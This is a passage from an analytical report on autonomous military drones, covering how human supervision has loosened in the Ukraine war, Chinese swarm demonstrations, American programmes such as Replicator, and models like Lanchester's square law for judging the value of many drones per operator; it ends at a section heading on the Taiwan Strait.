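Counting exports may also miss the most important step, when a drone gains the ability to choose its own targets. Kallenborn described autonomy as "a matter of programming", and Demir's concession suggests that Turkey could add it to a drone that lacked it. A government that already owns hundreds of hand-flown drones might need only a software update, which would not show up in a count of shipments.

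Making that software reliable is much harder than installing it. A careful army would have to test whether it can recognise civilians, wounded soldiers and unfamiliar uniforms, and then teach commanders where not to use it. The UNIDIR essay therefore predicts that the earliest users will be those most willing to tolerate errors, rather than the rich states that lead in developing the technology. Rich navies have used autonomous guns against missiles for decades, so the prediction fits only weapons that hunt people or vehicles in cluttered surroundings. For those weapons, it adds to Horowitz's theory that a government or armed group can avoid much of the organisational effort by skipping testing and supervision, if it does not mind killing the wrong people.

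## Ukraine: from one pilot per drone to one crew for several

The war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 has left a fuller record of how supervision loosens than the fighting in Libya, where outsiders never learned how much control people had over the Kargu-2s. Jammers cut the link between pilots and their drones, so developers wrote software to finish the attack. Pilots were also scarce, so crews began to run several drones at once. By the summer of 2026, Russia was testing drones that chose their own targets.

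### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases thousands of kilometres from the territory it controlled, using small explosive drones that it had smuggled close to the runways in wooden containers. *Drone Swarms* (2026), an essay in the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi, reports that the attack involved 117 drones and took 18 months to prepare.

Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that each drone reportedly had its own pilot. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* calls the drones partly autonomous and mentions autopilot and machine-vision software. Both could be right if software helped fly each drone while a pilot directed its attack.

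In that case the attack needed about as many willing pilots as drones. The drones did not coordinate with one another, because the planners had arranged the timing and the targets in advance. An attack like that is harder to repeat every day along a front line where the enemy jams radio links and hunts the pilots.

### Software takes over the last stretch

The pilot of a typical attack drone steers it by radio, watching video from its camera. Jammers drown out the signal, and because some vehicles carry their own, the link often fails just as the drone closes in. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, developers turned to machine vision to solve this problem. It lets a drone keep following a target the pilot has marked even if the link fails, the kind of lock-on attack that may have happened in Libya. Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet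 drones in the second half of 2023. In mid-2025 the institute judged that such drones still relied on people to tell targets apart.

The pilot remains in the loop but loses the chance to change the decision. If the link fails ten seconds before impact and a child then walks up to the truck, nobody can turn the drone away.

Drone crews can also counter jamming without taking this step. Some pilots control their drones through a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. Others hide their signals. Russian bloggers quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) say that the Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses, disguises its control signal among civilian wifi traffic. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War adds that no jammer can cover every frequency or run around the clock. These methods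 work only some of the time, though, while onboard software keeps working whatever happens to the link.

Suppliers, as well as enemies, can break the link. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones in November. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed. A state that depends on a foreign company for its connections therefore has another reason to want weapons that can operate without them.

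The software that lets a drone follow a truck is also part of what it needs to search for one. Barros says the Hornet can recognise and select a Russian truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to its pilot, but that the exact role of its artificial intelligence is unclear. In videos of its strikes, a red square appears around the target before the drone dives. The square could mark a target chosen by the pilot or by the software, and neither the manufacturer nor the Ukrainian army would explain it. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers have said the Bumblebee, a drone from the same company, can work with or without a pilot.

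### Too few pilots

Drone pilots have become prime targets. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. The article attributes much of the damage behind the lines to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. It also cites Mykhailo Fedorov, who disclosed on becoming defence minister that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation. Front-line units operate at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some at 30%.

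Drones are much easier to replace than trained operators. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine set aside about 30 billion euros for nine million drones in 2026, while RUSI says the country trained only 5,000 operators in 2025. That makes 1,800 drones for each new operator, or about five a day, although many experienced pilots were also flying. Each operator also depends on drivers, bomb assemblers and specialists in communications and jamming. Software that lets one pilot fly several drones does not replace this support crew.

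One response is to move pilots away from danger. Fedorov announced in April 2026 that crews were shooting down aerial targets with interceptor drones from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (2026). This protects pilots without reducing their control, but it needs a good connection and requires just as many pilots.

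Another response is to have each pilot operate several drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of each flight. One battalion that uses the system to carry cargo doubled its deliveries within a month.

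This arrangement need not weaken supervision in the final minutes of each flight. If the drones arrive five minutes apart and each needs three minutes of manual flying, one person can give each drone full attention. An attack could work the same way, with a real human decision for each target, but the defenders would have five minutes between drones to take cover or shoot. To have all the drones strike at once, commanders would have to use more operators or give up separate human decisions for each target.

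Russia has similar ambitions. In August 2025 a source in its defence industry told the state news agency TASS that Russian forces had combat-tested software that lets one operator control several attack drones and switch between them. The Institute for the Study of War interprets this as an attempt to reduce the need for people and training.

### Swarmer's crew of three

The best-known Ukrainian swarm software comes from Swarmer, which listed on Nasdaq in March 2026. Ukrainian units have used it in combat since April 2024. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One in 2025 that they had flown more than 70,000 operations with it, and Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026) puts the total above 100,000 by spring 2026. These figures come from the company, without a breakdown of how many operations involved groups of drones or attacks.

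Swarmer reduces the usual crew from nine people to three, a planner, a navigator and an operator. *Drone Swarms Go to War* and Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), both of which draw on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describe a typical mission with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers:

1. The operator sets the zone in which the drones will search.
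2. The reconnaissance drone finds a possible target, which the software marks in its video.
3. The operator orders the attack.
4. The drones decide which bomber goes first, and when, from their distance to the target, their batteries and their remaining bombs.
5. They keep attacking until the software recognises that the target has been destroyed, unless the operator aborts the mission.

A human approves the attack at the third step, but that single order could release 50 small bombs along a trench, since each bomber can carry up to 25. If the soldiers in the trench raised their hands after the tenth bomb, the software might well continue, because it checks for destruction and not for surrender. The operator could still abort, but the system can limit the operator to one transmission a minute to avoid interference, so the abort order could arrive up to a minute late.

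Kupriienko also imagines a looser arrangement, in which ten drones have orders to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment in a set area, which he compares to a NATO "kill box". He says whoever assigns the task must make sure there are no civilians in the area, as with rocket artillery. Nobody would approve the individual targets, so the drones would be autonomous weapons. He also says a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but not with a swarm. Perhaps he means that an operator can call off the whole group but not correct a single drone within it.

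The artillery comparison is fair in that a commander gives the order in both cases. A drone that looks for tanks may also spare a farmhouse that a rocket salvo would have hit. But artillery officers know roughly where their rockets will land a minute later. Drones may search for much longer while people move in and out of the area, so the commander's judgment at launch has to remain correct for the whole search.

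Swarmer designed the software for as many as 690 drones. In 2025 the company had tested 25 together and was preparing to test 100. Most combat missions used three, and some units had used eight, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. By spring 2026 Swarmer was working on groups of ten or more small attack drones. The table applies these group sizes to an attack with 117 drones, the number used in Spider's Web, and assumes that a crew of three can manage a group of any size.

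| Drones per group | Operators | All crew members |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (typical in combat) | 39 | 117 |
| 8 (largest reported in combat) | 15 | 45 |
| 25 (largest reported test) | 5 | 15 |
| 690 (design limit) | 1 | 3 |

At the typical group size, the crews would total 117 people, the same as the number of pilots in Spider's Web. Swarmer needs fewer people than a conventional crew of nine, but only in larger groups is there one person for several drones. The figures for 25 and 690 drones don't show whether one operator could check all the targets, which is a separate limit from fan-out.

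### Drones that attack without approval

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to that station, and that it then chose its exact target, probably the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

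The evidence is stronger than in Libya. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the about six drones in the group transmitted radio signals. The small Nvidia computer on board was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the same type of computer in two other drones. The account of the fatal drone still depends on Ukrainian officials and investigators, and Ukraine is a party to the war.

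Nobody could have stopped the Molniya after launch, but the blame lies fairly clearly with the people who chose a petrol station in a city and trained the software to look for propane tanks. Local air-defence officers say that Russia has repeatedly aimed these drones at petrol stations and military recruitment offices. The software narrowed the aim by a few metres, and the drone failed to reach the tanks. The launch order and the target list would matter more to a prosecutor than where the software aimed the drone at the end.

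Kryzhanivska reports that Russia used drones with autonomous guidance against Kyiv on 2 December. Ukrainian officials and analysts quoted in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, say that Russia increasingly relies on such drones there to get around jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, said that a jammed drone normally keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that one programmed differently strikes wherever it happens to be. The next day drones hit a shopping centre and a block of flats, killing at least five people, but it has not been established that jamming or target-seeking software sent them there.

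If Beskrestnov is right about the second program, the people who wrote it decided in advance that a lost drone should explode somewhere in a city of millions. They could foresee that it might hit homes, even if they could not have known which building it would hit. Jamming, which used to make many drones miss harmlessly, also becomes riskier for the defenders. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's view that jamming can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them, and that Ukraine has to import every missile that works against them.

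Ukraine's own position is less clear. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* says that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage, but also that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. Company representatives quoted in *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) described the rule as a ban on artificial intelligence in the final stage of interception. A literal ban would rule out ordinary lock-on software, so the rule probably concerns choosing the target.

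Fedorov made the most direct official statement in July 2026, shortly after he lost his post as defence minister. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports that he said Ukraine had used strikes on occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it. Those strikes are hard to reconcile with the ministry's rule, unless it makes an exception for tests. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from the strikes.

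The evidence for the older claim that drones flying without a video link killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024 remains weak. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone engineer who made the claim, said that ten quadcopters flew this way and that piloted drones later found a truck and "a couple" of soldiers that the quadcopters had hit. Nobody watched the attack, so he inferred the cause from what was left on the ground.

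Ukraine has loosened supervision most where the targets carry no people. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that in a combat test in June 2026, an operator selected an attacking drone with one click and software handled what Fedorov called 95% of the interception. Another interceptor, the Octopus, does not need human approval for each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The argument is strong for drones that arrive at 500 kilometres an hour, provided that the interceptor can tell them from crewed aircraft, which Patriot's software sometimes failed to do.

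### Large salvos and small swarms

*Drone Swarms Go to War* calls swarms of coordinating drones "a battlefield staple" in Ukraine. RUSI disagreed in July 2026, saying that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used them on any meaningful scale, and Militarnyi reached the same judgment in August. RUSI prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for what armies can now do. Both sides of the disagreement accept that Swarmer's groups coordinate, but most of them contain three drones.

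Militarnyi describes Russia as having mass without coordination. Russia launches hundreds of long-range drones in a night, mixed with decoys, but each generally follows its own assigned route, and there is no public evidence that the drones reassign targets among themselves when some are shot down. Ukraine's drones can divide up roles and adjust to losses, but they fly in small groups.

The newest reports do not change this. The Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, and so no obvious way to exchange information in flight. In the December attacks on Kyiv, an analyst quoted by Kryzhanivska counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over 48 hours, but Zelensky said Russia launched them one after another. Russian sources claimed in November that Ukraine had sent 28 armed ground robots into a single assault, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic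 Assault Near Lyman*, but the claim does not establish that the robots coordinated with one another.

As far as public evidence shows, the judgment still held in early December 2026, though an army might have reason to hide a successful swarm. Supervision had loosened even without a swarm, because a drone can pick its own target whether or not it communicates with other drones.

### Who decided, in a group of drones

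When several drones act together, a rule determines when their separate observations lead to an attack. Oktenli points out that engineers and commanders set this rule long before the drones fly, and that if the design never required a human decision, a commander cannot find one afterwards. He distinguishes three patterns.

Oktenli says responsibility is easiest to trace when a group of drones attacks only if every drone's own targeting threshold has been met, and gives the example of small Ukrainian teams early in the war, in which people confirmed each step. The example no longer applies if software alone decides that each threshold has been met, because the log will then contain several confirmations but none from a human.

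A large drone operation works if enough of its drones reach their targets, and its planners accept that many will not. Oktenli thinks responsibility spreads across the whole operation, since no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful. Spider's Web could also have lost many drones and still succeeded, but each drone had its own pilot, so an investigator could have traced every strike to a person. This suggests that responsibility becomes diffuse when software also takes over the individual choices.

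When a lead drone coordinates and the others follow, it is easy to tell where a decision was made, but anyone who deceives the leader deceives the whole group. Oktenli would ask whether the person who set the leader's limits understood what the followers would do. Kupriienko says that Swarmer's drones have no leader. In the typical mission, though, both bombers rely on what the reconnaissance drone has seen, so if it marks a target wrongly, they repeat the error unless the operator notices.

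The rule also affects how often a group attacks the wrong target. Suppose each of three drones mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one 10% of the time and recognises a real military lorry 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the group attacks at the following rates.

| Rule | Attacks a civilian lorry | Attacks a military lorry |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 73% |
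| Any two must agree | 2.8% | 97% |
| One leader decides | 10% | 90% |

A commander who chooses the leader rule instead of requiring all three drones to agree accepts a hundred times as many attacks on civilian lorries in return for more hits. An investigator could question the commander about that decision. But real drones seldom make errors independently. Three drones running the same software may all misidentify the same lorry, and requiring them to agree would then protect its driver little better than relying on one drone.

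### What a tamper-evident record can establish

Oktenli considers a tamper-evident record, which reveals any later alteration, a minimum requirement for autonomous weapons. It could store the probability the software assigned to each identification, the factors behind it, whether the sensors agreed, when each step happened and whether the software's assessment fluctuated. With Swarmer, such a record could show whether the operator approved a particular trench as a target or only a search zone. Together with the video, it could also establish whether bombs kept falling after a surrender.

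The log could not show whether the information the drone acted on was true. Oktenli imagines an enemy who feeds a swarm slightly false information over several weeks. The log entries would be consistent with one another, but the swarm would still attack the wrong place. He therefore wants armies to protect and document the data a swarm relies on, along with its decisions.

The practical obstacles seen in Libya also remain. The explosion may destroy the record, and the army may refuse to hand over whatever survives. A drone without a radio cannot send a copy before it explodes. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a good deal only because the Russians had left the computer unencrypted, a mistake they can easily correct.

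Records can show whether human approval is a real check on the software, even before a disputed strike occurs. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine. The Cipher Brief suggests that armies count how often operators overrule the software and treat approval rates near 100% under heavy workloads as a warning. This would apply to systems such as Avengers, Ukrainian software that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to check. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since the software may usually be right, so inspectors would also have to insert known mistakes and see whether operators caught them.

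Tamper-evident records therefore help most when a person has made a decision that somebody might later deny, and much less when the weapon's design left nobody to decide. Oktenli's better remedy is that the lawyers who review a new weapon should be able to say where a human makes a judgment in each of its modes. If they cannot, the state learns of the responsibility gap before the weapon kills anyone.

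### A substitute for soldiers

Drones have helped Ukraine fight with fewer soldiers. *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, published by NV, attributes to drones about 95% of Russian losses along the front line. Most of that effect came from cheap drones with human pilots, since full autonomy is still rare, according to The Cipher Brief. Ground robots also spare soldiers without choosing targets. Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, a total that includes supply runs and evacuations. In late 2025, armed robots held front-line positions for 45 days, but people steered them from a safe distance.

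Autonomy made a narrower contribution by letting drones hit targets despite jamming and making small crews more productive. Ninety people can form ten conventional crews of nine or thirty Swarmer crews of three. Autonomy may also have helped the Hornet reach supply roads up to 160 kilometres behind the front, where Russian drivers had felt safe. Nobody has published a comparison of similar units with and without such software, so the size of the gain is unknown. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) quotes Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use, as saying that artificial intelligence can make a force "10,000 times more effective". He has a commercial interest in the claim, and no battlefield result comes close to that figure.

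Ukraine could not keep whatever advantage it had to itself for long. Russia's Lancets had machine vision before Swarmer's software entered combat. Russia claimed a combat test of one-to-many control about 16 months after Swarmer's debut, and by mid-2026 both countries were testing drones that select their own targets. Both armies faced the same jamming and could buy the same parts, so the similar dates do not prove copying. The Nvidia computer costs a few hundred dollars, and some Russian systems run on a hobbyist's computer that costs about $100. Each side also studies the other's wreckage. Russian volunteers took apart a downed Hornet and wrote a 100-page report on it.

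Once both sides have the software, the smaller army may gain little relative to the larger one. Suppose one country has 10,000 pilots and its enemy has 20,000. If each pilot can fly three drones instead of one, the two sides can fly 30,000 and 60,000, and the ratio has not changed. The smaller country closes the gap only if the larger one runs short of drones before it runs short of pilots. The contest then depends less on recruits and more on factories, imported parts and money. That suits Ukraine better than a contest of infantry, but Russia can build thousands of long-range attack drones a month.

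## China's test of 200 drones under one soldier, and the American programmes

Ukraine and Russia have put several drones under one crew in their war. China and the United States are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, and both want one person to direct far more. In January 2026 Chinese state television claimed that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. In 2023 the Pentagon set out to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. By most accounts it fell short, and by late 2026 it was setting up a new military command for such drones.

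### What Chinese television showed

On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV aired details of a swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology, which is affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post's account of the broadcast, describes footage of researchers watching the live status of several drones on a screen. Each drone could reportedly switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack.

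The figure of 200 comes from CCTV, which reported that "even a single person" could control that many fixed-wing drones launched at once from several vehicles. This claim is about what the system can do and does not establish that one soldier did it during the test. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, an Asia Society newsletter, also say only that a soldier "could" control the swarm. The trade news site DroneXL went further and reported that the PLA had broadcast footage of one operator directing 200 drones.

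Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that the drones divide up tasks by negotiating with one another. He also said the team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and that a jammed drone could plan its own route and keep searching.

None of these accounts describes a decision that the soldier made. DroneXL supposes that the soldier sets objectives and monitors the drones, because that is what controlling a swarm usually means. That is probably right, since nobody could fly 200 aircraft by hand, but it leaves open who approves the targets. If each drone proposed one target, approving them all would take the soldier 100 minutes at 30 seconds each, or almost seven hours at two minutes each. In a fast attack, the soldier would therefore have to approve targets in batches or let the drones choose.

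### The 96-drone demonstration

Two months later CCTV presented a second system, Atlas, made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), its script and shot list, makes it easier to separate the pictures from the commentary. The film shows a vehicle launching drones, an operator at work, screens showing the test range, and a drone hitting a target. An engineer, Zhang Wei, says that the swarm has "autonomously identified the command vehicle" among three similar-looking targets and will now carry out "an autonomous strike".

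The claim that one operator can control up to 96 drones appears only in the script, and the film's last shot of the swarm is an animation. The strike is also weak evidence that the software can recognise targets. A drone choosing at random among the three would be right a third of the time, and a state broadcaster would be unlikely to air a miss.

Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so it takes about two minutes and 20 seconds to empty. A 96-drone swarm needs two vehicles. If both launched together and the drones attacked at the rate they took off, an operator would have a second and a half to approve each attack.

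People presumably told Atlas to look for a command vehicle and where to look, and the software then picked one of the three. It is unknown whether the operator had to confirm that choice, which determines whether Atlas acted as an autonomous weapon. CETC's engineers have suggested that it could work without confirmation. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes them as saying that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal". If the mission includes the attack, the drones can attack without human approval whenever the link fails.

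Hosford thinks similar claims from Chinese civilian companies lend CETC some credibility, but those companies also have drones to sell, so their claims add little. CETC's admissions are more informative. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises a September article in which CETC's research institute warned that a spectacle of hundreds of drones is not the same as combat effectiveness. The institute considers swarms of identical drones mature, but says that mixed swarms still struggle when an enemy denies them communications, that small targets in cluttered surroundings remain difficult, and that tactics against an adaptive opponent are still exploratory. It also complained of duplicated projects and hype.

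DARPA's trial at Fort Campbell used fewer drones, but the researchers published detailed data on the commanders' workload. China has released no comparable data for either system, so outsiders cannot tell how well one person supervised even the drones that flew.

### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, an American programme to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in 18 to 24 months. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) quotes her as saying it would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning "more ships, more missiles, more forces". The systems had to be "attritable", or cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. An enemy would have many more targets to find, and might have to use an expensive missile on each.

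*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is an insiders' history. Hicks chose drones partly because the armed services had resisted them for years, and partly because the Chinese company DJI dominated the market for small drones and many of their components. The first phase cost about $1 billion over two years. The Pentagon considered more than 500 companies and gave contracts to over 30, three-quarters of them outside the traditional defence industry. Its purchases included the Switchblade 600 loitering munition and software to help drones from different manufacturers work together.

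By the August 2025 deadline, the armed forces had received hundreds of systems, according to several current and former defence officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). In *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, Maher (2025) reports that the team led by T.S. Allen, the programme's former director, had delivered hundreds and put thousands more under contract, and that Allen thought the goal was within reach when he left a few months earlier. Responsible Statecraft quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as telling Congress in June 2025 of "enormous strides". Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, write that they cannot say whether the programme met its goal on time.

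Money arrived late because Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months into the year, and in 2025 Congress only extended the previous year's spending. The machines also had problems. DroneXL lists an uncrewed boat that went adrift after its steering failed, target-recognition software that failed during drills, and reconnaissance boats that lacked the range for the Pacific. The reported causes did not include a shortage of operators or a rule that people must approve attacks.

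### The successors

In 2025 the first phase of Replicator passed to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, while a second phase, which focused on defence against drones, went to a separate task force. Hicks and Sherman estimate that a budget law of July 2025 provided another $4 billion to $8 billion for the kinds of systems Replicator had bought.

The sums have since grown much larger. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports that the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative in the 2027 budget, and that in October Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion more for autonomous and robotic systems. Hegseth expects the country to have "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones this year and eventually millions. An earlier $1 billion scheme is meant to supply about 340,000 small drones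 over two years, or about $2,900 each. If Replicator's billion had bought 3,000 systems, each would have cost more than $300,000. The two programmes are buying very different machines, and most of the cheap ones cannot cross a wide strait, let alone an ocean.

The American military's organisation is changing too. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate's armed services committee proposed a command for robot warfare under a four-star general. Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an interim team, Project Agincourt, which is to prepare the command over a year. It also describes new career paths for soldiers who specialise in robotics.

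As of early December the command was still mostly a plan. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending President Donald Trump a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial working capability. Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

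The Pentagon also has a programme to let one person direct different kinds of uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator and described in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The Pentagon evaluated how well operators could task, manage and understand the vehicles. This mostly tested steering, which the Fort Campbell trial had already shown to be the easier part of supervising an armed swarm. The Congressional Research Service had asked in 2025 how many people would be needed for thousands of drones, and software like this is the Pentagon's main way of keeping that number down.

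### What ten drones per operator could be worth

A simple model explains why armies find high units per operator so attractive. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published it during the First World War. Two forces, A and B, shoot at each other. Each member of A destroys enemies at a rate α, and each member of B does so at a rate β, so that these two numbers measure quality:

*rate at which B loses drones = α × A*

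*rate at which A loses drones = β × B*

During the fight, α × A² and β × B² shrink at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes and the side that starts with the larger value wins. Under this rule, known as Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a larger force has more shooters and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

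Suppose two countries each have 1,000 operators and equally good drones. Each operator flies one drone in the first country and supervises ten in the second, so the second has 10,000 drones to the first's 1,000. Having ten times as many drones makes the second country's force a hundred times as strong, and the first would need drones a hundred times as good to match it. With drones of equal quality, the second country would destroy all 1,000 enemy drones and lose about 50 of its own.

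Few technical improvements could make up a hundredfold difference in quality. If the model were right and operators were the only limit, a country that learned to supervise ten drones per person a few years before its rival would have an enormous advantage.

### Where the model fails

Operators are seldom the only limit. In the table, the opponent has 1,000 drones in every row except the last, and what limits the country with ten drones per operator varies. The figures are hypothetical.

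| Limit | Drones it can use | Quality advantage the opponent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operators only | 10,000 | 100 times |
| Air defences destroy half on the way | 5,000 | 25 times |
| Factories have supplied only 3,000 | 3,000 | 9 times |
| Jamming leaves working links for 2,000 | 2,000 | 4 times |
| The opponent adopts the same software | 10,000 against 10,000 | None |

Factories matter even more than the table suggests, because Lanchester assumed that survivors keep shooting, whereas many attack drones destroy themselves when they strike. If 1,000 operators each used ten one-way drones a day, the 340,000 small drones that the Pentagon planned to buy over two years would last 34 days, after which the number of operators would hardly matter.

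This favours China. Hicks and Sherman write that China's hold on the supply chain left the United States in an "untenable position", and Hosford judges that China is far ahead in batteries, which power most small drones. Chips are a partial exception, as a PLA colonel quoted by DroneXL admits that American export restrictions have affected Chinese AI research "to some degree". But a drone needs far less computing power than a data centre, and the small Nvidia computers found inside Russian drones show how easily such parts get past sanctions.

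The radio link limits how many drones an operator can direct. DroneXL (2026) interprets Chinese research on swarms that keep hunting while jammed as an attempt to remove this weakness, though its writer doubts the software would work as well in battle as on paper.

Defences can also weaken the square law. The law applies when each shot hits one drone, so that a large swarm spreads the enemy's fire thinly. A microwave weapon damages the electronics of everything in its beam, so it destroys more drones when more arrive together. If it always destroys half of the drones in its beam, sending ten times as many leaves ten times as many survivors, with no extra benefit from spreading the enemy's fire. Morris and colleagues report that the Chinese manufacturer NORINCO claims a range of three kilometres for its truck-mounted Hurricane 3000, which it designed for use against swarms.

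Finally, drones in current wars mostly attack vehicles, guns and people, and only some fight other drones. The square law is best understood as an upper estimate of the advantage that numbers give when all other conditions are favourable.

### Who gains

These limits have led to disagreement about which states would gain most, and one view is that large industrial powers would. Horowitz, whose theory of how weapons spread fits the Kargu-2, uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons, and he advised Hicks while she was planning Replicator. His theory also implies that fewer states should manage to build a million cheap drones, replace them every month and reorganise an army around them, because that takes far more money and effort than buying a few. The Autonomous Warfare Command is an attempt at such a reorganisation. China's factories give it an advantage in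 building and replacing drones, but neither China nor the United States has yet tested its organisation in a long drone war.

Others think the attacker gains. EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) quotes Wang Yunfei, a Chinese military commentator, who expects swarms arriving in several waves and from several directions to overwhelm air defences. Cost is part of the argument. DroneXL compares a $10,000 drone with a $1 million interceptor missile. At those prices, 96 drones cost $960,000, while shooting them all down with missiles would cost $96 million. The same article mentions Ukrainian interceptor drones that cost $2,500. Ninety-six of those would cost $240,000, a quarter of what the attacker spends. The attacker's cost advantage could therefore last only until the defender buys cheap interceptors in quantity.

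Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), argue that the advantage can shift between attacker and defender as both sides build more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, growing investment first helps the attacker and later the defender. The same could happen with drones. In a hypothetical example, a defender has to protect ten harbours, and each interceptor stops one drone. The attacker can choose any harbour, but there is only room for 50 drones to attack it at a time.

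- With 100 drones and 100 interceptors, the defender can place ten interceptors at each harbour, and 40 of the 50 attacking drones get through.
- With 1,000 of each, every harbour has 100 interceptors, and none of the 50 gets through. The defender can then move in more interceptors before the next wave.

The result depends on the limit of 50 and on having time between waves. If attackers can send 1,000 drones over one harbour at once, more investment keeps helping them. Still, the example suggests that a weapon which favours attackers in small numbers may not do so when both sides have millions. The American budget request fits this possibility, with $14.4 billion for defence against drones, not much less than the $16.9 billion for buying them.

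Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), expect less change of any kind. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. They argue that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming and need support from other forces, as Turkey's did in Libya. They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones did not by themselves favour the attacker or make weak states as powerful as strong ones.

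Their cases ended before Ukraine and Russia used small drones by the million, and mostly involved fewer, larger drones. Drones in such numbers have changed how soldiers move and supply themselves near the Ukrainian front. But the main argument has held up fairly well there, because neither army has achieved a decisive breakthrough with drones, and each new method has met a countermeasure within months. A war between China and the United States would also involve satellites, submarines and long-range missiles, which a lead in drones alone would not offset.

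### The Taiwan Strait

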